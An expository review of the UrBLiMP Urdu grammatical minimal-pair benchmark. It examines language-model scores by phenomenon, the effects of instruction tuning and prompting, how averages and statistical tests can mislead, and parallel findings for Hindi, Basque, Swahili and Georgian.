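Adeeba and colleagues tested honorifics with sentences containing a respectful title or form of address, such as *ji*, which requires a plural verb. *Ram lamba hai* ("Ram is tall") has no such title, so its verb is singular. In *behan ji mujh se naraz thin* ("Sister was upset with me"), the plural verb *thin* shows respect for one woman, and the ungrammatical version has the singular *thi*. The smallest Gemma base model scored 73.2%, while the DeepSeek model got all but one of the 153 pairs right.

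The participial pairs test a verb form placed before a noun. *Asani se khola gaya darwaza band kiya ja sakta hai* means "The door that was easily opened can be closed". The faulty version replaces the perfective *khola* with the imperfective *kholta*. Models averaged 84.6%, much lower than for the perfective after *ne*, so models that handle aspect well in a main verb can be less reliable when the verb describes a noun.

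To test word order, Adeeba and colleagues moved a noun out of its relative clause. *Jo bat hai vo bolo*, "Say what the matter is", becomes *jo hai vo bolo bat*, with *bat*, "matter", at the end. GPT-4o chose the intended sentence in 99–100% of the pairs, depending on the prompt, and Alif did so in 97.0%. Some of the smaller models scored between 82% and 86%. These lower scores fit the claim in the paper's abstract that all models still struggle with flexible word order, but GPT-4o's scores do not.

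Ergativity was GPT-4o's weakest phenomenon with its best prompt. It scored 93.7%, compared with 96.4% for Llama-3-70B and 97.7% for native speakers. However, the abstract also singles out ergativity as something GPT-4o handles at a nearly human level.

### Larger models and further training

Among the Gemma 3 base models, the average score rose from 86.7% with 1 billion parameters to 88.1% with 4 billion and 92.7% with 12 billion, then fell slightly to 92.4% with 27 billion. The 12B and 27B models were significantly better than the two smaller ones, but not significantly different from each other.

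Average accuracy levelled off largely because accuracy on experiencer pronouns fell from 94.1% in the 12B model to 84.2% in the 27B model. Without these pronouns, the average would have risen slightly, from 92.5% to 93.3%. The 27B model was better at subject–verb agreement, ergativity and oblique forms.

Some smaller models beat larger ones. For instance, Gemma 3 27B outscored Llama-3-70B on all three kinds of subject–verb agreement. Adeeba and colleagues write that a statistical test confirmed this difference, but the test they report compared scores across phenomena and found no significant differences between Gemma 12B, Gemma 27B, Llama-3-70B and Alif. With only ten scores per model, the test could easily miss a real difference, so it doesn't show that the four are equally good.

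Alif, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers trained further on Urdu, provides some evidence that more Urdu training helps. It averaged 93.3%, compared with 90.7% for Llama-3-8B, and came close to a Llama model almost nine times its size.

| Paradigm or phenomenon | Llama-3-8B | Alif |
|---|---|---|
| Verb gender | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Oblique adjectives | 72.5% | 83.3% |
| Oblique masculine nouns | 85.0% | 92.0% |
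| Word order | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Verb number | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| Noun–adjective agreement | 89.5% | 89.0% |

Most of Alif's largest gains are in areas where Llama-3-8B was weak, though verb number hardly changed. Adeeba and colleagues call Llama-3-8B Alif's base model, but elsewhere they say that Alif was built from Llama 3.1 8B, a later version that they didn't test. Some of the improvement may have come from that version. *Instruction-Tuned Urdu LLMs* (2026) reports that *UrduLLaMA 1.1*, another Llama model with further Urdu training, also improved on its starting point. Its average rose from 50.7 to 65.3, but on questions about 14 culturally specific subjects, not on grammar.

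Instruction tuning had the opposite effect in Gemma. Average accuracy fell by 15 points in the 1B model, 9 in the 4B, 7 in the 12B and 6 in the 27B. In the 27B model, accuracy fell most on experiencer pronouns, from 84.2% to 56.1%, which is only a little better than guessing. Accuracy on oblique pronouns fell from 96.3% to 75.5%, but accuracy on verb gender fell by less than two points and accuracy on aspect stayed at 100%.

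It is unclear why pronouns are so vulnerable. Training on conversations might make a model assign more probability to sentences that start with *main*, "I", which would lower its score on the experiencer pairs even if it hadn't lost the rule for when to use *mujhe*. Adeeba and colleagues didn't test this. The smaller Granite model improved on experiencer pronouns after instruction tuning, from 77.0% to 92.1%, so the effect isn't universal. On MultiBLiMP's Urdu agreement pairs, instruction tuning made almost no difference to Gemma 27B.

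### Asking GPT-4o in three ways

GPT-4o had to choose between sentences labelled A and B, in random order. Adeeba and colleagues tried three prompts. The basic prompt asked which sentence was grammatically acceptable. For grammar prompting, they first had GPT-4o explain the relevant phenomenon to a beginner, then put its explanation before the question. The last prompt added an instruction to reason step by step.

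| Phenomenon | Basic prompt | With explanation | With explanation and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorific | 86.9% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Dative object | 94.3% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Ergativity | 93.4% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Oblique forms | 96.2% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 96.7% | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Average of all ten phenomena | 95.7% | 97.4% | 94.3% |

The explanation helped most with honorifics. The basic prompt doesn't mention respect, so GPT-4o may have accepted the singular verb for one person until the explanation drew attention to the title. Explaining the rule for ergativity made almost no difference.

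*Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) introduced grammar prompting and tested it on English, Chinese and Russian. The paper also tested whether any extra text would help as much as a relevant explanation. On difficult English pairs, GPT-4o averaged 90.2% with a relevant explanation, 75.8% with one about an unrelated construction, and 77.8% with explanations of every paradigm at once. Both the content of the explanation and being told which rule to apply therefore mattered.

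That is a reason to be cautious about the 97.4% in Urdu. The explanation directs GPT-4o to the feature that differs between the sentences, which a writer of Urdu has to notice without help. Adeeba and colleagues also didn't report results with an unrelated explanation, so they can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of a longer prompt.

In English, Scheinberg and colleagues got their best result, 95.2% for GPT-4o, by combining step-by-step reasoning with an explanation. In Urdu, the same combination did worse than the basic prompt. One reason may be that Scheinberg and colleagues selected paradigms that were hard for GPT-4o, whereas it already got most of the Urdu pairs right, so reasoning could fix fewer mistakes and introduce more.

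They also noticed that models often begin their reasoning by paraphrasing or translating the sentences, which can hide the grammatical difference. An English translation of an Urdu pair would usually lose the verb's gender and the noun's oblique form. This could explain the drops on agreement and oblique forms, but someone would have to read GPT-4o's reasoning on the pairs it got wrong to confirm it.

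With the basic prompt, GPT-4o got all 101 word-order pairs right, but it scored 97.5% when tested again on the subset that native speakers had judged. It must have answered at least one pair differently the second time, perhaps because the sentences appeared in a different order.

### Small models trained only on Urdu

*DunbaaBERT* (Maab, Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested ten masked language models on all 19 paradigms. The two best models were trained only on Urdu. HPLT-BERT averaged 97.3%, and the best version of the paper's own DunbaaBERT model averaged 97.0%. Each has about 125 million parameters. Llama-3-70B has more than 500 times as many, but its average over the same 19 paradigms is 93.8%.

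The Urdu models did well even on the paradigms that were hardest for the general models. HPLT-BERT got 98.1% of the verb-gender pairs right and DunbaaBERT got 99.3%, and both scored at least 94% on oblique nouns and adjectives. DunbaaBERT was weaker on agreement with a bare object, at 90.0%. So a model doesn't need to be very large to do well on these paradigms. But the scores don't isolate the benefit of training only on Urdu, because masked models can use the words after a noun or pronoun, such as *ne* or *pasand aya*, when they predict its form.

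Scores for masked models also depend heavily on how researchers compute them. Maab and colleagues report that multilingual BERT got 18.5% of the experiencer pairs right, whereas Adeeba and colleagues report 82.0%. On aspect, the figures are 98.8% and 70.8%, respectively. Adeeba and colleagues used pseudo-perplexity, while Maab and colleagues say only that they compared the sentences' probabilities.

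The earlier figures may also be unreliable. Adeeba and colleagues give multilingual BERT 81.36% on noun–adjective agreement, but a score on 200 pairs must be a multiple of 0.5%. They may have left out some pairs for this model or made an error in the table. Until someone reruns multilingual BERT with both methods, neither set of results reliably shows how well the model handles Urdu grammar.

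## What does a single average score hide?

UrBLiMP reports average scores of 93.3% for Alif, which was adapted for Urdu, and 92.4% for the Gemma 3 27B base model. Adeeba and colleagues conclude that the two perform comparably, but the models' scores on individual paradigms differ widely.

| Paradigm | Gemma 3 27B | Alif |
|---|---|---|
| Verb number | 97.1% | 77.7% |
| Verb gender | 92.5% | 80.9% |
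| Oblique adjectives | 94.1% | 83.3% |
| Agreement with a bare object | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Word order | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Honorifics | 84.3% | 98.0% |
| Experiencer pronouns | 84.2% | 98.0% |
| Published average | 92.4% | 93.3% |

Gemma and Alif have close average scores, but they differ by at least ten points in six of the 19 paradigms. Gemma is better at matching a verb to its subject or object, and Alif is better at honorifics and experiencer pronouns, so these differences cancel out in the averages.

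Averages can also hide failures in English. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report that Llama-3-70B averages 84.2% on BLiMP but scores about 50%, no better than guessing, on one paradigm about reflexive pronouns and another about questions. Llama-3-8B has a slightly lower average, 83.4%, but scores five or six points higher than the larger model on both paradigms.

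A large improvement on one paradigm can be hard to see in an average. Renduchintala and Bhatia replaced 1% of a small model's training text with documents containing the reflexive construction, and its accuracy on that paradigm rose from 37.2% to 78.9%. A gain of that size adds only 0.6 points to an average of 67 paradigms.

### Three ways to average the same scores

An average also depends on how much each test counts. If a model scores a₁, a₂ and so on in k paradigms, which have n₁, n₂ and so on pairs, there are two obvious choices:

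Unweighted average = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / k

Weighted average = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + nₖaₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

On the three ergativity paradigms, Llama-3-8B scores 98.02% for the perfective verb after *ne*, 97.34% for default agreement and 79.00% for agreement with a bare object. Adeeba and colleagues report the unweighted average, 91.45%. Weighting by the number of pairs in each paradigm (1,009, 451 and 200) raises the average to 95.5%. Neither average shows that the model got 21% of the object-agreement pairs wrong.

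Adeeba and colleagues calculate the overall benchmark score by averaging the paradigms within each phenomenon, then averaging the ten phenomena with equal weight. The next table compares this score with the scores from weighting every paradigm or every pair equally. The last column assumes that the five oblique paradigms have 100, 102, 102, 103 and 1,000 pairs, the sizes that fit their published percentages.

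| Model | Equal phenomena (published) | Equal paradigms | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 94.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Alif | 93.3% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.7% | 92.5% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.4% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.7% | 88.2% | 89.7% |

Alif ranks second by the published method but fourth by either of the other two. Gemma 3 27B moves from fourth to second, and ties with Llama-3-70B when every pair counts equally. Alif benefits from the published method because it does well on experiencer pronouns, honorifics, participles and word order. Each of these phenomena has only one paradigm, so together they make up 40% of the published average but only 21% of the paradigms and 17% of the pairs.

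None of the three methods is clearly right. Weighting phenomena equally makes word order count as much as all of subject–verb agreement, and one word-order pair count about 30 times as much as one pair testing the perfective after *ne*. Weighting pairs equally favours whatever was easy to collect, and two paradigms, the perfective after *ne* and oblique pronouns, would determine 35% of the score. Measuring how often a model goes wrong in ordinary Urdu would require weighting each paradigm by how often its construction occurs, and UrBLiMP doesn't include those frequencies.

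An average score doesn't reflect anything the benchmark leaves out. Adeeba and colleagues acknowledge that UrBLiMP has no pairs for "each other", which needs *ko* in sentences like "the children are hitting each other". It also has none for words like "ever". *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual collection of pairs for such words, includes 60 in Urdu. EuroLLM 9B got 53.3% of them right, compared with 87.6% of the Urdu agreement pairs in MultiBLiMP. Llama-3-70B scored about 98% on both, so a model that does well on agreement may or may not do well on words like "ever".

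### When a preference for the masculine looks like knowledge

Some of the scores in an average can be high for the wrong reason. A model that always chose masculine verbs would score 100% on UrBLiMP's default-agreement pairs and fail every pair in which the verb must agree with a feminine bare object.

| Model | Default agreement | Agreement with a bare object | Verb gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
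| Alif | 98.2% | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek's 70B Llama | 97.6% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 56.5% | 77.5% | 57.3% |

All four Llama-based models score 7 to 18 points higher on default agreement than on object agreement, and they are also fairly weak on verb gender. A preference for masculine forms would produce this pattern, but this is only an inference because there are no separate results for each gender. Object agreement may instead be harder for these models, or they may have learned default agreement especially well.

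A simple calculation shows how much a preference could matter. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the pairs in both paradigms and chooses the masculine in a share m of the rest. If all the bare objects are feminine, its scores will be:

Default agreement = k + (1 − k)m

Object agreement = k + (1 − k)(1 − m)

The two scores add up to 1 + k. For Llama-3-8B, k is therefore 0.973 + 0.790 − 1, or about 76%, and m is about 89%. For Gemma 3 27B, k is 86% and m is 43%. On these assumptions, Gemma is better at agreement than Llama-3-8B even though it scores five points lower on default agreement. If some of the bare objects are masculine, the preference has also inflated Llama's object-agreement score, and Llama's k is below 76%.

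The small Gemma model in the last row has the opposite pattern. It may often match the verb to the object whether or not the object has *ko*, which would raise its score on bare objects and lower it on default agreement. Averaging the two paradigms would hide both shortcuts.

Other research makes a masculine preference plausible. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) found that an English model defaulted to "he" and used "she" only when there was enough evidence that the person was a woman. "He" was nearly four times as common as "she" in its training text. But frequency can't fully explain such defaults, because the same model's default grammatical number was the less common one.

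In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) taught small French models new nouns made by blending pairs such as *bague* ("ring", feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). The models could learn a noun's gender from one or two examples and apply it in other constructions. But even after ten examples, they were less accurate with feminine nouns than with masculine ones. The 25 native French speakers who took a similar test also favoured the masculine, so this bias can coexist with knowledge of the rule.

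Translation models have a related problem. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) used a paired measure and found that models often kept the masculine word for a stereotypically male profession even when the sentence contained "she". The reverse error did not show the same pattern, a difference that ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed.

### Tests that every model passes

A very easy test raises every model's average. Seven of the ten base models in the main UrBLiMP comparison scored 100% on aspect, and the other three scored at least 97.5%. If a model's average over the other nine phenomena is A, adding a perfect aspect score changes it to:

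(9A + 100) / 10 = A + (100 − A) / 10

Including the aspect test raises weaker models' averages more. Llama-3-70B averages 94.1% without aspect and 94.7% with it, while the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B goes from 68.4% to 71.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from about 26 points to 23. Weighting each test by its number of pairs gives easy tests even more influence, because aspect, oblique verbs and the perfective after *ne* make up more than a quarter of UrBLiMP's pairs.

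A test is saturated when its scores are near the maximum and can no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation with an index, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as exp(−R²). R is the spread among the top scores, usually the best five, adjusted for their uncertainty. The index is close to 1 when the top scores are nearly identical and falls as they spread out. It is 0.22 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions where the top scores span 11.4 points. The top five scores on UrBLiMP's aspect paradigm are identical.

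Paradigms on which every good model scores 100% are still worth running, because a new or badly trained model may fail them, as mT5-small did on aspect. But their results are more useful when reported separately as a pass or fail than when counted as a tenth of the average.

### How precise is one paradigm's score?

Breaking an average into 19 parts has a cost, since each part rests on fewer pairs. If a model gets a share p of n pairs right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

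1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Llama-3-70B got 91.0% of the 200 object-agreement pairs right, with a margin of error of about 4.0 points either way. Gemma 3 27B got 91.1% of the 101 word-order pairs right, with a margin of about 5.6 points. For a score of 97% on a paradigm with 1,009 pairs, the margin is only 1.1 points. Much of the detail in a table of paradigm scores is therefore too fine to interpret, especially the second decimal place.

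The formula also gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow for small tests. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a perfect score the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 400 correct aspect pairs don't prove that a model never makes mistakes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. It runs from 99.0% to 100% for the aspect score, and from 83.9% to 95.2% for Gemma's word-order score.

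Bowyer and colleagues add that researchers should treat each part of a benchmark separately instead of relying on its total size. A total of 5,696 pairs doesn't make the score on 101 of them any more precise.

All these margins assume the pairs are independent. Adeeba and colleagues use the sentence about the guard and Raja to illustrate both the *ko* pairs and the perfective pairs, so some sentences may appear in more than one paradigm. One difficult sentence could therefore make a model fail several pairs. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, notes that allowing for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error. The effect in UrBLiMP is probably much smaller, but calculating it requires knowing which pairs share a source.

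### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Adeeba and colleagues claim that the top models are comparable, based on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test compares two models by taking the difference in their scores on each phenomenon, ranking the differences by size and checking whether the ranks favour one model. For Alif and Gemma 3 27B, the test excludes aspect because both scored 100% on it, which leaves nine differences. Alif is ahead on four phenomena, whose ranks add up to 24, and Gemma is ahead on five, whose ranks add up to 21.

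The models' totals are almost equal because large differences in one direction offset large differences in the other, so the difference in totals is far from significant (p = 0.91). The test only compares overall performance, and two models with opposite strengths can produce the same result as two nearly identical models.

The small number of scores also makes it hard to get a statistically significant result. Adeeba and colleagues compared four models in pairs, which makes six comparisons, and used a correction that requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0083. With nine phenomena, a model can reach that threshold only if it beats the other model on all nine, or on all but the one where their scores differ least.

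A significance test on the pairs instead of the phenomena can give a different answer. Llama-3-70B's published average is 2.3 points above Gemma 3 27B's, and the margin of error for that difference is about 1.3 points if the pairs are independent. Chance in the choice of pairs would therefore not easily explain the difference, although it disappears when every pair has equal weight. Alif's 0.8-point lead over Gemma is within its margin of error.

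Researchers need an equivalence test to show that two models are equally good. They decide beforehand the largest difference they would treat as negligible, such as two points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this test to study changes in models' behaviour. In a paradigm with 100 or 200 pairs, the interval will usually be too wide to fit within such a limit.

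### Reporting an average without losing the detail

Averages still have advantages. The margin of error for Gemma 3 27B's published average is about one point, far smaller than for most of its paradigm scores. A single score also makes it easier to compare results across many tasks. Maab and colleagues, for example, list an overall UrBLiMP score next to scores for classifying news articles and detecting sentiment.

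An average also protects against selective reading. If two equally good models take 19 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 62% chance that at least one will appear to show a difference. A developer free to choose which paradigm to publicise would nearly always find a flattering one.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing a second number, HARMONY, that measures how evenly performance is distributed around the average. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low when a few parts of the benchmark dominate. They calculated it for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. When they removed very similar questions, accuracy changed little on benchmarks with high HARMONY but often shifted significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical test PubMedQA.

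However, HARMONY would be a poor substitute for UrBLiMP's 19 paradigm scores, which are few enough to print in full. It scales each gap by the typical spread in the model's own scores, so it doesn't measure how large the gaps are. If a benchmark had two equally large parts and a model scored 60% on one and 100% on the other, both scores would be equally far from the average, so HARMONY would be a perfect 1.

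A better report would give the average, state how it was weighted, and list every paradigm with its size and interval. It would also name the weakest paradigm next to the average, as in this table.

| Model | Published average | Weakest paradigm | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 94.7% | Verb gender | 83.1% | 78.2–87.2% |
| Alif | 93.3% | Verb number | 77.7% | 71.5–82.8% |
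| Gemma 3 27B | 92.4% | Oblique masculine nouns | 84.0% | 75.6–89.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.7% | Verb gender | 67.0% | 61.2–72.4% |

The lowest of 19 scores is probably partly due to bad luck, so it tends to make a model look a little worse than it is. Testing the model on new pairs for the same paradigm would show whether the weakness is real. Llama-3-8B's problem with verb gender is too large to be explained by bad luck, but the intervals for Gemma and Llama-3-70B overlap almost completely.

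For comparing models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference on each question, because models often find the same questions hard. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for the standard error:

SE = √(Var(s_A − s_B) / n)

On object agreement, Gemma 3 27B got 188 of 200 pairs right and Llama-3-70B got 182, a difference of three percentage points. If Llama failed the same 12 pairs as Gemma plus six more, the margin of error on that difference is 2.4 points, and the difference is probably real. If the two models failed entirely different pairs, the margin is 5.4 points, and the difference could easily be chance. The published percentages fit both cases, so researchers need to release the results for each pair.

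Better statistics can't reveal a masculine preference if every correct answer is masculine. That requires matched tests with opposite correct answers, which Urdu makes easy to write:

- *Nadya ne gari ko chalaya hai*, "Nadya has driven the car", where the verb must be masculine.
- *Nadya ne gari chalayi hai*, "Nadya has driven a car", where it must be feminine.

A model would get credit only for choosing the right verb in both sentences. A model that always chose the masculine verb would then score 0%, as would one that always made the verb agree with the object. Random guessing would score 25%. Like d′, this scoring gives no credit for merely preferring one gender.

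## Do the same weaknesses appear in Hindi, Basque, Swahili and Georgian?

Kryvosheieva and Levy tested aspect in Hindi and agreement in Basque and Swahili, and Gallagher and Heyer tested case in Georgian. In Basque and Georgian, models had the most trouble with forms that are rare in ordinary text. Rarity explains less of the models' trouble in Hindi and Swahili.

Kryvosheieva and Levy tested 18 models from five families, all released between 2018 and 2022, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models range in size from multilingual BERT (178 million parameters) to the largest version of BLOOM (176 billion).

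| Language | What the tests cover | Tests | Average accuracy | Best model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Verb aspect with and without *ne* | 6 | 87.3% | 93.1% |
| Basque | Verb agreement with subjects and objects | 8 | 74.1% | 92.6% |
| Swahili | Agreement with the subject's noun class | 6 | 50.4% | 60.1% |

These averages don't show that Swahili is harder for models than Hindi, because each language has tests of a different part of grammar.

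### Hindi: choosing the verb after *ne*

In Hindi, as in Urdu, a transitive subject takes *ne* when the verb is perfective. *Sanr inki gajar khata hai*, "the bull eats their carrot", has no *ne*, so the verb has to be the habitual *khata*, not the perfective *khaya*. Half of the tests have *ne* after the subject and need the perfective. The object also varies from "carrot" to "their carrot" to "their friend's carrot", and the longer objects put more words between the subject and the verb.

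Most models did well on these Hindi pairs, and more recent models averaged 97.0% on the similar Urdu pairs. The recent models that Jumelet and colleagues tested all scored above 98% on 1,447 Hindi pairs testing agreement with the subject, compared with 88% to 98% on their Urdu pairs. Neither set of Hindi tests covers agreement with an object or default agreement, both of which caused more errors in Urdu than the choice of aspect did.

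The exception was multilingual BERT, which preferred the habitual verb even after *ne*. This doesn't seem to be because habitual verbs are more common in Hindi. Kryvosheieva and Levy found more perfective verbs than habitual ones in a treebank, 641 to 515 overall and 284 to 190 in clauses with the same word order as the test sentences. The treebank may not be typical of the Hindi Wikipedia articles that multilingual BERT learned from, so these counts don't completely rule out frequency as the cause.

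Another possibility is influence from English. *Multilingual BERT has an accent* (Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky, 2022) compared multilingual BERT with models trained only on Spanish or only on Greek. Spanish speakers can leave out a subject pronoun, and Greek speakers can put the subject before or after the verb. In both languages, multilingual BERT favoured the option closer to English more than the single-language model did. English has nothing like *ne*, so a similar influence might lead the model to ignore it in Hindi. But that wouldn't explain why the model prefers the habitual, and nobody has tested the idea on Hindi aspect.

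Multilingual BERT's internal numbers seem to partly reflect ergative marking. In *Deep Subjecthood* (2021), classifiers learned to tell transitive subjects from objects using these numbers, then labelled intransitive subjects, which an ergative language groups with objects. They labelled more of these as objects in Basque, Hindi and Urdu than in most of the other 21 languages, though Finnish and Estonian, which aren't ergative, showed a similar tendency. This result doesn't mean the model uses the information when it chooses a verb.

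### Basque: a verb that agrees with three nouns

A Basque verb agrees with its subject, its direct object and its indirect object. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg, 2018) gives the example *kutxazainek bezeroari liburuak eman dizkiote*, "the cashiers gave the books to the customer". *Eman* means "give", and the auxiliary verb *dizkiote* shows that more than one person gave more than one thing to a single person. The endings on the nouns show case and number.

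| Case | What it marks | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutive | Intransitive subject or direct object | *-a* | *-ak* |
| Ergative | Transitive subject | *-ak* | *-ek* |
| Dative | Indirect object | *-ari* | *-ei* |

The ending *-ak* can mark either the plural absolutive or the singular ergative, so *pertsonak zuhaitzak ikusten ditu* normally means "the person sees the trees" but can also mean "the tree sees the people."

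Kryvosheieva and Levy changed the auxiliary to make their pairs:

- *Saltzaileak tomateak prestatu zituen* (salesman tomatoes prepare AUXILIARY), "The salesman prepared the tomatoes".
- \**Saltzaileak tomateak prestatu zuen*, with an auxiliary for a single object.

The *-it-* in *zituen* marks the object as plural. If the subject were plural too, a model could choose the right auxiliary while wrongly connecting *-it-* with the subject. Kryvosheieva and Levy therefore made sure the noun being tested always differed in number from the others.

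Eight of the 18 models scored significantly above chance on all eight Basque tests. The others had trouble mainly with indirect objects. On each of the five tests that include one, at least one model scored significantly below chance, even when the test was about agreement with the subject or direct object. This happened on only one of the three tests without an indirect object.

Kryvosheieva and Levy suggest that two causes combine. Indirect objects are rare, with 1,021 in a Basque treebank compared with 7,508 direct objects and 8,595 subjects. Sentences with an indirect object also use completely different auxiliaries, so a model can't infer these auxiliaries from the more common sentences and has to learn them from few examples.

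Separate auxiliaries alone probably don't cause the problem. Intransitive and transitive verbs also take different auxiliaries, but both kinds of sentence are common and models had less trouble with them.

Larger models usually did better. In Meta's XGLM family, accuracy on subject agreement in sentences with both a direct and an indirect object rose by about 3.5 points for each extra billion parameters. This figure excludes the 4.5-billion-parameter version, which came last in its family on seven of the eight Basque tests. Meta trained that version on 134 languages instead of the 30 used for the others, and Kryvosheieva and Levy suspect that its training data contained too little Basque.

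### An earlier Basque study

Ravfogel and colleagues had already found a problem with indirect objects in 2018, using an LSTM trained on about 936,000 sentences from the Basque Wikipedia. They hid an auxiliary and had the network predict from the rest of the sentence whether its agreement for each of the three cases was singular, plural or none.

| Case | Accuracy | Recall | Recall in sentences with one verb |
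|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutive | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Ergative | 87.1% | 80.0% | 89.0% |
| Dative | 98.0% | 54.9% | 74.7% |

Recall is the share of the arguments present that the network detected. The dative has the highest accuracy but by far the lowest recall. Only about 3.5% of the sentences contain a dative, so a network that always predicted "none" would be about 96.5% accurate without detecting any.

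The ergative results have a different explanation. Basque speakers often leave out the subject, and 55% of the sentences whose verb marks a plural ergative subject contain no noun ending in *-ek*. In those sentences, the network has to predict the subject's number from context. Ambiguity also accounts for some of the errors, since removing every sentence with the ambiguous *-ak* raised ergative accuracy from 87.1% to 90.9%.

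Ravfogel and colleagues also reversed the task so that the network wouldn't have to supply information that isn't in the sentence. They removed the case endings from the nouns, kept the verbs intact and had the network restore the endings. The F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most of the endings and makes few false guesses, was 85.5 for the absolutive singular *-a*, 78.2 for the ergative plural *-ek* and 65.0 for the dative plural *-ei*. The dative plural was therefore the hardest ending even when the verb specified which nouns to expect.

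Newer models score much higher on Basque grammar. *Sub-1B Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Urbizu, Corral and colleagues, 2025) reports results on BL2MP, a collection of Basque minimal pairs. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. After further training on a mixture that included a 521-million-word Basque collection, it scored 88.9%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama adapted for Basque scored 89.2%, so extra size made little difference on this test once a model had trained on enough Basque.

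Models scored between about 89% and 99% on the 273 Basque pairs that Jumelet and colleagues made. Those pairs test only agreement with the subject, and Urbizu and colleagues report only an overall score for BL2MP, so these models could still be weak on indirect objects.

### Swahili: agreement across other nouns

Swahili sorts its nouns into classes, partly by meaning and partly by number, much as other languages sort theirs by gender. There are 18 classes, and each has its own prefix, which is sometimes silent. Verbs and adjectives take a prefix that matches the noun. Kryvosheieva and Levy give this pair:

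- *Nyumba za wanasayansi hawa wazee ni nyekundu* (houses of scientists these old are red), "The houses of these old scientists are red".
- \**Nyumba za wanasayansi hawa wazee ni wekundu*, where "red" agrees with the scientists.

In every Swahili pair, a phrase containing a second noun comes between the subject and the word that must agree with it. The phrase ranges from "of scientists" to "of these old scientists that jumped". The agreeing word is a verb in some tests and an adjective in others.

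Most scores were between 30% and 70%. Only three were higher, all on the simplest test, in which just "of" and a noun separate the subject from a verb. XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters was the only model to score significantly above chance on every Swahili test, and three versions of BLOOM did so on none. Adding "these" before a verb lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points.

In Hindi, by contrast, putting more words between *ne* and the verb didn't lower accuracy, and scores generally rose a little. The likely reason is that nothing in the added words ("their friend's carrot") suggests that the verb should be habitual instead of perfective. In Swahili, the added words *hawa* ("these") and *wazee* ("old") both agree with "scientists", so each makes the wrong prefix look more suitable.

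The misleading noun, which has no equivalent in the Hindi tests, also makes the Swahili average hard to compare with the other two. It always belongs to a different class from the subject, so a model that always followed the nearest noun would score close to 0%. A score near 50% could come from guessing, or from following the subject in some sentences and the nearest noun in others.

Some of the Swahili pairs may have been difficult for people too, since two of the original eight tests failed the check by speakers. But those tests may have failed because some participants didn't know Swahili well. Participants reported that it was their first language, and Kryvosheieva and Levy checked this claim with two control questions, which someone who didn't know the language could pass by guessing a quarter of the time.

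Jumelet and colleagues have no Swahili pairs, so their results don't show how much newer models have improved.

### Georgian: three cases for the same noun

In Georgian, the cases of the subject and object follow one of three patterns, depending on the form of the verb. Gallagher and Heyer illustrate these patterns with sentences about a father building a house.

| Verb form | Sentence | "Father" | "House" |
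|---|---|---|---|
| Present | *Mama sakhls ashenebs*, "Father builds a house" | Nominative | Dative |
| Past | *Mamam sakhli aashena*, "Father built a house" | Ergative | Nominative |
| Perfect | *Mamas sakhli aushenebia*, "Father has built a house" | Dative | Nominative |

Speakers use the perfect when they have evidence that something happened. It reverses the present-tense pattern, so the dative marks the subject instead of the object. A model can't get both patterns right by learning one case for subjects and another for objects.

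Gallagher and Heyer used sentences from a treebank to make 370 tests, each with the same noun in all three cases. There are 50 tests for each subject and each object in the table, plus 70 for nominative subjects of intransitive verbs. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

The seven models tested were fairly small, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The table below shows scores averaged over the tests for each case, using word scores for the masked models and sentence scores for the two left-to-right models, for the reason given earlier.

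| Model | Score based on | Nominative | Dative | Ergative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT-BERT-ka | Word | 98% | 72% | 40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | Word | 93% | 55% | 34% |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | Word | 90% | 54% | 26% |
| RemBERT | Word | 65% | 24% | 14% |
| Multilingual BERT | Word | 97% | 39% | 8% |
| mGPT-ka | Sentence | 99% | 89% | 84% |
| GPT2-geo | Sentence | 68% | 36% | 16% |

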